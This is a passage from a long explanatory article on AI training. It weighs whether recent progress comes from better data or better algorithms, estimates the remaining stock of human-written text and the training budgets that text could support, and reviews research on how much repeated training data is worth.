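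Sutskever's claim that ideas need only modest computers has weaker support. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and many methods that do well in small tests disappoint in large runs. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most valuable methods behind DeepSeek-V3's cheap training run work best with a lot of compute. But people often invent such methods at small scale, as they did with the Transformer. Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, came out of hobbyist competitions to train tiny models quickly and now competes with the standard rule in large training runs, according to *AutoData* (2026).

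A company needs a large computer to find out which ideas are good, even if researchers can come up with them using a small one, so if good ideas are scarce, limited compute is part of the reason. This is consistent with OpenAI using only a small share of its research compute for final training runs in 2024.

### Better models or better data

So far, "algorithms" has meant any improvement that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most of this improvement comes from better data. Ho considers his argument the best case for that view. Millidge observed that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers had moved from barely sorted web pages to carefully processed and often model-written text, much of it aimed at the tasks that models are tested on. He compared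 the result to a pupil tutored for a particular kind of exam. He made exceptions, including reinforcement learning, and said that his argument rested on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

In September 2026, Patel published an experiment of this kind. It used one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The datasets ran from a collection of web pages popular on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had selected from a far larger crawl. The experimenters trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions,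 rather than by loss, because each model would have the lowest loss on text like its own training data.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The effects of data and recipe on the test score mostly added up, so a better recipe did not need a particular dataset to work. But the compute savings overlap, since their combined rate of 1.57 times a year comes to about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times you would get by multiplying 12 by 3.7.

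The researchers warned against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Their largest run used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Much of the work on model design keeps very large runs from breaking down or makes them fit on the available hardware, and a small experiment does not measure those benefits. They also expected data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They tuned little apart from the learning rate, and left out model-written data and everything after pretraining.

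The choice of test affects which dataset looks best. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older and much smaller Reddit-based dataset. The tests consist of general questions in English, so the patents probably helped little, but an exam on patent law might have reversed the order.

The choice of measure also explains much of the apparent conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who left only a modest gap for data to explain. Both they and Ho's team measured loss on fixed texts. A dataset full of worked mathematics problems could make a model much better at mathematics without helping it predict Wikipedia articles, so a study of loss would show almost no gain. Test scores would show the improvement, but they would also rise if the data were chosen to resemble the tests. Gundlach and colleagues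 did no experiments on data. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, though the researchers who made that comparison reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

Changing only the data can have a clear effect, even at small scale. *AutoData* describes a public competition to train a nanochat model to a set score as fast as possible, in which switching from one filtered web dataset to another cut the time by about 27%.

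Critics of the label "data progress" reply that filtering is itself a method. The newer dataset in that competition required no new text, but somebody had to decide what makes a page useful, build a program to find such pages and run experiments to confirm the choice. By that standard, most of the 12-fold gain in Patel's experiment came from research, since most of the datasets are different selections from the same web archive. Someone worried about running out of text would find this less encouraging, because better selection uses a fixed stock more effectively without adding to it.

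Filtering may also lose its value as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat every filtered version. They extrapolate that an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, so filters should remain worthwhile for years.

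The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, while a data filter's advantage shrinks. Even if data matters more than model design at 10^19 FLOP, design could matter more at 10^26, but nobody has published a comparison at that scale. Data and design may also affect each other more than Patel's experiment suggests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can almost disappear among well-tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Better data helps models learn more skills within the same training budget, which makes those differences easier to see.

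### What experiments can separate

Researchers can separate the effect of data from that of model design at a chosen scale and on a chosen test by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can also count physical compute reasonably well when a developer discloses enough. But they cannot separate data from model design in the same way using the historical record, and Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

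Even data and compute are hard to separate when models write the training data. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of that model's training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if one leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, as estimates of algorithmic progress usually do. Those estimates therefore credit better methods with some gains that came from compute used in other training runs. Distillation also helps less when a developer is trying to build the world's best model, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

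Ho thinks that both better data and scale-dependent methods matter, and that neither clearly explains the whole trend. He leans towards data because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which methods that help only in larger runs cannot explain. Better data could explain it, but so could advances in reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments measured. If data is the main explanation, research ideas have been getting more out of a limited supply of text, and how long that can continue depends partly on how much text is left.

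## How much human-written text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI researchers, gives the most detailed estimate of the remaining text. It puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, the same figure that DePue uses. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. However, the 300 trillion counts some text several times, because the team assumed that developers would train on it more than once. The amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

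### From web pages to tokens

Google does not publish the size of its search index, so the team estimated it. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of clean web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied by word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

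The average page in Common Crawl contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The stock is therefore

tokens = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token

which comes to about 440 trillion. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the team arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, filtering removed about 30% of a web dataset, and models trained on the rest were better than models trained on hand-picked collections. In another, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the raw text. The team assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates. That leaves about 50 trillion to 200 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens.

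The last step accounts for repeated passes over the same text during training. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. The team lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is kept and repetition triples its value, the result is equivalent to roughly 300 trillion tokens.

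As a check, the team also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding earlier years, when there were fewer users, gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That total includes private platforms, so it is an upper limit on what a search engine could find.

The stock of human-written text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear as fast as new ones arrive. Studies have found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be dropping pages it considers worthless.

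In 2022, Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It says it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality at the time, roughly half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can be better than those sources, which made the estimate five times larger. Experiments with training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. The expected date became four years later although nobody had found new text, and it could change again if developers change their minds about which text is usable.

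### When training runs would use it up

The team projected demand in two ways. In about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, the amount of training text grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The other projection starts from training compute and converts it into text at 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 in the formula C = 6ND gives

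D = √(20C/6)

Averaging the two projections gives 2028 as the most likely year for a single training run to use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The team expected the stock to be around 400 trillion tokens by then, enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or a hundred times the compute of Grok 4.

Overtraining would exhaust the stock of human-written text sooner. A model trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that overtraining by this factor would exhaust the stock in 2027, with a training run of only 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times as much text and would have exhausted the stock in 2025.

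These overtraining factors come from a model of a developer's profits. The developer has a fixed amount of compute for both training and serving customers, who buy more when the model is better or cheaper. If customers care little about price, the most profitable choice is to train on close to 20 tokens per parameter. If they respond strongly to both price and quality, overtraining by a factor of 100 can be profitable. In practice, developers overtrain small models much more than large ones. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100, but the 70-billion-parameter version by only about ten.

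### What developers have disclosed

If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024, they would have reached nearly 60 trillion by mid-2026. The largest disclosed datasets are smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models, more than twice the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion for its main pretraining stage, and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion. All of these are mixture-of-experts models, so the table counts only the parameters each token passes through.

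| Model | Year | Tokens in pretraining | Parameters used per token | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | 35 billion | 860 |
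| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | Over 35 trillion | 48 billion | Over 730 |

The largest dataset here belongs to a model from April 2025, and no developer has disclosed a larger one since. Most of the developers still seem to have had text to spare, though the lack of a larger dataset could mean that good text is already hard to find. Their training runs were fairly small. Under the 6ND rule, none took much more than 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need only about 6 trillion tokens, and most of the developers used five or six times as many.

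The number of training tokens can also overstate the amount of human writing. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data were generated for that dataset. Developers also repeat some text and leave some unused. Microsoft used no synthetic data in pretraining and published an unusually detailed breakdown:

| Type of text | Unique tokens | Average passes |
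|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 trillion | 0.06 |

Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens in total, less than a third of the roughly 100 trillion that the Epoch estimate implies. The estimate could still be right, because Microsoft left nearly half of its general web text and almost all of its text in other languages unused, and so had little reason to collect more. But it had so little mathematics text that it trained the model on all of it five times. A developer can therefore run short of the kinds of text it most wants long before it runs short of text overall.

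This also helps explain why published estimates differ so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and describes current datasets as approaching that limit. Most of the datasets in the table above are already at least three times that size, so their developers must be including text that a stricter definition of quality would leave out.

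### What outsiders can infer about closed models

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can decide what to reveal about their training data. Even a company that lets anyone download its model may keep the data private. For example, Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3 and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

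Outsiders can only estimate how many tokens a model was trained on by working backwards from estimates of compute. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13 trillion tokens. For Grok 4, the result depends heavily on the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. If xAI had spent all 5 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, 120 trillion at Olmo 3's ratio of 170, and 240 trillion at 700, a typical ratio for the 2026 models above.

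The last figure is more than twice the estimated amount of unique text, so xAI must have used a lower ratio, repeated its text, added synthetic text or spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can tell which. The largest closed models may already have been trained on most of the usable web, or on less of it than a much smaller open model was.

### What makes the usable stock smaller

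Quality filtering removes the most text, but the right amount to remove depends on the size of the training run. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found that larger models can learn from text that would make smaller ones perform worse. A developer with enough compute might therefore use more than the 10% to 40% of the web that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for.

Near-duplicates seem to become more of a problem as models grow. Microsoft AI trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and mathematics and the other with extra code. The science-heavy model was better at predicting unseen scientific text early in training, as smaller experiments had suggested, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through. Microsoft's researchers suspect the cause was two scientific sources with many near-copies, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the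 other. This is only a hypothesis, because the mixtures differed in other ways too. If it is right, a large model gets less out of a collection than its token count suggests.

To find duplicates, Microsoft's software looks for identical text, pages built from the same template, and documents that different people wrote independently but that say almost the same thing, such as solutions to a common programming exercise.

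A growing share of new text online comes from AI models, so the web can grow without adding human writing. Microsoft tries to remove AI-generated text from the data it collects. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering out pages that programs have generated in bulk, because training on them can make models worse.

Publishers can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, though a crawler can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind several popular training datasets, found that within a year publishers had newly restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, and the company also excludes sites on a US government list of piracy markets. It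 does not report how much text it loses through these exclusions.

### What could be added

Private messages and social media posts are the largest untapped source of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. The team doubt that developers could use it all, because doing so would seriously violate people's privacy, much of the writing is probably poor, and rival companies control different parts of it. Microsoft, which runs large email and office services, did not pretrain on private customer data unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it.

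Books are valuable training data, but there are few of them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites a count of about 635,000 non-fiction books from before 2000 and 1.3 million from after in LibGen, a pirate library. Villalobos and colleagues tokenized a sample of books and found an average of about 140,000 tokens per book, so all of LibGen's non-fiction would come to less than 0.3 trillion tokens. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. Scanning them all would yield around 18 trillion tokens, about half of what LongCat-2.0 was trained on.

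Transcripts of online video would add a similar amount. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. If all of it contained continuous, fast speech, at 160 words a minute, ten years of uploads would contain about 32 trillion tokens. The real total is lower, because much of the video is music, silence or repetition.

Images and video may provide more training data, but nobody knows how much a language model could learn from them. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as 30 tokens of text, a compromise between estimates of 3 and several hundred. At that rate, they estimate that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. The video figure relies on an estimate of 100 trillion tokens for YouTube, but their own inputs give nearly three times that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a frame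 of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from video.

Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than any training run has cost.

### How expensive a run the text can support

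The amount of usable text can now be turned into a budget. Suppose a developer trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, and reads each text once. With r tokens per parameter, the model has D/r parameters, and the run takes

C = 6D²/r

At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion unique tokens are enough to train a model with 5 trillion parameters, which takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This run would cost about $5 billion at the earlier rate of $160 million for 10^26 FLOP, which assumed $2 per chip-hour. With 300 trillion unique tokens, the model could have 15 trillion parameters. Training it would be the run described earlier, which takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP and would cost $43 billion.

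On these assumptions, text would run short at a training cost within the forecast range of $10 billion to $100 billion, or a little below it. Even the $5 billion run would cost about six times the same method's estimate for Grok 4.

The cost of the largest training run that the available text can support grows with the square of the amount of text, so Epoch's interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens corresponds to runs costing $5 billion to $480 billion. If publishers blocked 5% of the text, the largest run would shrink by 10%, and if they blocked 28%, by almost half.

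The $43 billion figure is also based on all 300 trillion tokens being distinct. If only about 100 trillion are, the developer would have to train on those several times. A repeated token usually improves a model less than a new one, so matching the effect of 300 trillion distinct tokens would require training on more than 300 trillion tokens in total, which would cost more than $43 billion.

At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, the two runs would cost $6.6 billion and $59 billion. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same computation would cost less than half as much in three years, and developers would run out of text on a smaller budget.

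The assumption of a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter matters more:

| Tokens per parameter used | Run supported by 100 trillion tokens | Run supported by 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal, dense) | $4.8 billion | $43 billion |
| 100 (overtrained fivefold) | $1.0 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 170 (Olmo 3) | $560 million | $5.1 billion |
| 700 (typical of the 2026 open models) | $140 million | $1.2 billion |

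Most leading open models are now mixture-of-experts models, for which 20 tokens per parameter may be far too low. Microsoft AI estimates that the compute-optimal range for its own design is roughly 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. If that holds for much larger runs, 100 trillion tokens would be enough for a run costing only $500 million to $1 billion, which is well below the forecast range and close to what Grok 4 cost.

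A developer who ran short of text at that point could still spend more by building a model that uses more parameters for each token. The model would cost more to run and gain less from each dollar of training, but it would not need more text. The $5 billion and $43 billion in the first row are therefore the most a developer can spend before the model becomes too large for its data, even by the standard for dense models.

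Developers could go further and keep enlarging the model on a fixed stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues used the refitted Chinchilla law to calculate the gains from doing this with 300 trillion tokens. The gains would at most match those from a hundredfold increase in compute with plentiful text, but would take 100 to 1,000 times the starting compute. Starting from a $43 billion run, that would cost between $4 trillion and $43 trillion at the same $2 per chip-hour.

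## What repeated data is worth

The $5 billion and $43 billion runs calculated earlier use every token once. Repeating tokens takes more compute but no new text, so if every repeat were as useful as the first pass, text would never run short. Experiments since 2023 show that the first few repeats are nearly as useful, but that later ones make the model worse under ordinary training methods.

### The four-pass rule

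In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 passes over their data. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, the first on 178 billion unique tokens and the second on four passes over 44 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. The team found that repeating data for up to about four passes made no significant difference to loss or to performance on tasks.

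To describe longer runs, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number, the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(m − 1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and m is the number of passes. R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the team estimated it at about 15. With that value, four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. More passes can never raise this above 16 times.

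The formula always predicts that another pass will lower the loss, if only by a tiny amount, because D′ grows with every pass. But some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models got worse partway through training, including those trained for 44 passes. The researchers acknowledged that the formula does not capture this, and expected better training settings to prevent it. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they also left out most of the overfitted runs when they estimated the formula's constants. The formula is a reasonable guide to the first few passes, but it cannot be used to predict when more passes will make a model worse.

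### When another pass makes a model worse

The cause is overfitting: the model memorises details peculiar to its training text, such as the exact wording of one article, which don't help it predict anything else. Large models have more room for such details. In 2026, Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mU)^β + P(m − 1)N/U

The third term treats repeated tokens as fresh, so another pass always reduces it. The last term grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how badly a given training method overfits. Loss is lowest when one more pass would add as much to the last term as it takes off the third, which happens when

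m^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β) ÷ (PN)

The team's fitted constants imply that a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens should make about eight passes over them, while a model four times larger should make only about three.

This law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the team's runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. In a harder test, the team used each law to choose a model size and a number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP of compute, then trained a model with each choice. For their own law, they used a more flexible version in which the penalty grows faster than the number of passes.

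| Law used to plan the run | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting every token as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Past a certain budget, a developer short of text should use extra compute to train a larger model, with fewer passes over the text.

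Muennighoff's team had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's results instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the team's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99% and reversed the recommendation.

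### What sets the price of a repeat

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and for each one they also trained a model of the same size on equally many fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on one number:

z = (m − 1) × N ÷ U

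The overfitting penalty depends on the same combination, z. The extra loss was about 0.02 × z^1.07 in bits per byte, a measure of loss that can be compared across tokenizers. If a run with 20 training tokens per parameter makes four passes over its data, it has five unique tokens per parameter and repeats them three times. So z is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the extra loss is about 0.01. That is hardly noticeable beside a total loss of about 1, which agrees with the four-pass rule. If the same 20 tokens per parameter come from 16 passes, z is 15 ÷ 1.25 = 12 and the extra loss is about 0.3.

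Repeating data sometimes made a model worse than training on it once. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 runs that repeated data with a single pass over the same text, and 21 of them finished with a higher loss than the single pass.

The formula also resolves a disagreement about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. They do if the amount of unique text stays the same. On a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to under four for one with 2 billion. But when Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and was about four on ordinary web text. A frontier developer has a far larger model than any in these experiments but also far more text, so the experiments may be more relevant than their small scale suggests.

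To put a value on repeated tokens, Chai and Xiong worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. In the second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half after about

m = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts every token the model reads, including repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this gives 5.5 passes, although the measured figure was slightly lower, at four to five. At 300 tokens per parameter it gives 10.6. An overtrained model can therefore reuse its text about twice as many times before the value halves. The half is an average, so the most recent pass is worth less.

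On this measure, 5.5 passes over a dataset are as useful as 3.3 times as much fresh text, and 10.6 passes are as useful as 5.8 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a multiplier of three to five for repeated data when they estimated the stock of text, and that range still looks about right.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which covers models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, also finds that the value of a repeated token depends on the circumstances and eventually levels off. But Chai and Xiong note that the value falls in that study as tokens per parameter increase, while in their own it rises. They suspect that the other study's method, which infers the value from a fitted law, magnifies small errors. The two studies also used very different amounts of weight decay, a setting that strongly affects overfitting.

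### Where extra compute stops helping

Suppose a developer has a fixed pool of text and a fixed training method, but more and more compute. Chai and Xiong used their fitted laws to find the best model size and number of passes at each budget. At first, both should grow roughly as the square root of compute. Then the loss reaches a minimum:

| Unique tokens | Parameters at the minimum | Passes | Compute (FLOP) |
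|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10^18 |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10^19 |

Past these points, any further spending within the range they tested raises the loss, whether it pays for another pass or for a larger model. The text can absorb about 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run, and no more. (The last row stops at the largest model in the experiment, so its true minimum may lie somewhat further on.)

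The point at which repeating data stops helping matters more than the exact value of a repeated token. Diminishing returns only make each improvement more expensive, but in these results, improvement stops at five or six passes unless there is new text or a new method.

Chai and Xiong point out that models much larger than theirs, with under five training tokens per parameter, might still improve. Lovelace and colleagues recommend moving in that direction, and it worked in the test above, but their later runs suggest that this also stops helping eventually. With 500 million unique tokens, raising compute from 2 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP and following the law worsened perplexity from 17.73 to 18.16. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute worsened it from 22.91 to 23.13.

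The figure of five or six passes depends on the training method, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that, with 10 million to 100 million unique tokens and a fixed model size, loss was lowest after 9 to 14 passes. Larger models reached that point sooner. Muennighoff's team got their best results on 100 million tokens with 20 to 60 times the usual number of both passes and parameters. All of these studies found a limit, but developers can change how many passes it takes to reach it.

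### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from repeated data is stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a pattern survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising this setting tenfold cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. In the earlier example of 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens, their constants then put the best run at about 16 passes instead of eight. With the stronger setting and 250 million unique tokens, perplexity fell from 22.93 to 20.34 as compute rose from 3 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, while the usual setting had stopped improving over that range. Stronger weight decay raises the loss when the model trains on everything only once, so it makes sense only when text is scarce.

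In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford investigated how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. For their largest models, the best weight decay was more than 30 times the usual value. With weight decay tuned this way, loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. A model trained in the usual way would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match that result. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raises that figure to 2.29.

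They did better with ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Yang and colleagues give the reason in a simplified mathematical model. Part of the error is common to every member because they all learned from the same text, and the rest differs from one to the next. Averaging E models gives

error = shared part + (individual part ÷ E)

and overfitting late in training adds mainly to the individual part, which averaging reduces. In their language-model experiments, an ensemble of four beat a single model twice as wide, at equal compute, by 0.16 in loss. Kim's team found that five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were worth 3.75 times as much text, or 5.17 times if one extrapolates to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

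An ensemble is expensive to use because every member has to process every request. Kim's team therefore had an ensemble of eight small models write text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the running cost.

Saving text this way takes a huge amount of compute. The single model with 1.4 billion parameters had seven parameters for every unique token and made eight passes over the data. With the same ratio and number of passes, training on 100 trillion unique tokens would require a model with 700 trillion parameters and cost about $5.4 trillion at the prices used earlier. Kim's team expect the gain to persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. A developer with a realistic budget could get some of the benefit, mostly from weight decay, which adds no compute.

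Small specialised collections are more promising. Kim's team continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. A good part of that gain came from adjusting the batch size, a training setting that was not adjusted for the 73-billion-token run.

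Batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. Developers like large batches because thousands of chips can share the work. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches delay overfitting, probably because they make the updates noisier. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, smaller batches raised the best number of passes over a billion unique tokens from 8 to 20. The number rose to 32 when Min also cut the documents into new sequences for every pass and made two changes to how the model stores its vocabulary. Together, these changes reduced loss from 3.124 to 2.946.

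Small batches require many more steps, however, and each step has to wait for the one before it. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, could need over 20 years to reach its near-optimal stopping point. The longest worthwhile run is 6 to 14 months by the estimate given earlier. But Min also finds that a smaller batch on fewer chips can beat a larger one even under a deadline, so developers could use part of this gain.

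Another approach is to vary the text between repetitions. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on every passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised wording. The method lowered loss across models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even after weight decay had been tuned. For datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

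The largest reported saving in data comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every second pass. Between copies, they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, so that the model moved away from its previous solution. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies, using text that none had been trained on to choose the weight of each. After 960 passes in total, the combined copies performed as well as the reference method would with about 12.9 times as much text.

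Most of that gain came from ensembling in general. A plain ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 passes, reached about ten times on the same scale. The 12.9 was measured against a simple training recipe, while Kim's team at Stanford measured its 5.17 against a tuned one, so the two figures aren't comparable. The 960 passes took about 10^21 FLOP. With plentiful text, that much compute could train a compute-optimal model on nearly 60 billion tokens, almost 600 times as many as Mandal and colleagues used.

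### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models always predict the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and predicts them from the tokens that remain on both sides. The hidden tokens change every time, so the model gets a new prediction task when a passage is repeated.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models, ranging from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On 100 million unique tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. Repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes in diffusion models, compared with four in ordinary models. The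 constant R* in the effective-data formula was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary models in the same experiments. In a single pass, however, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

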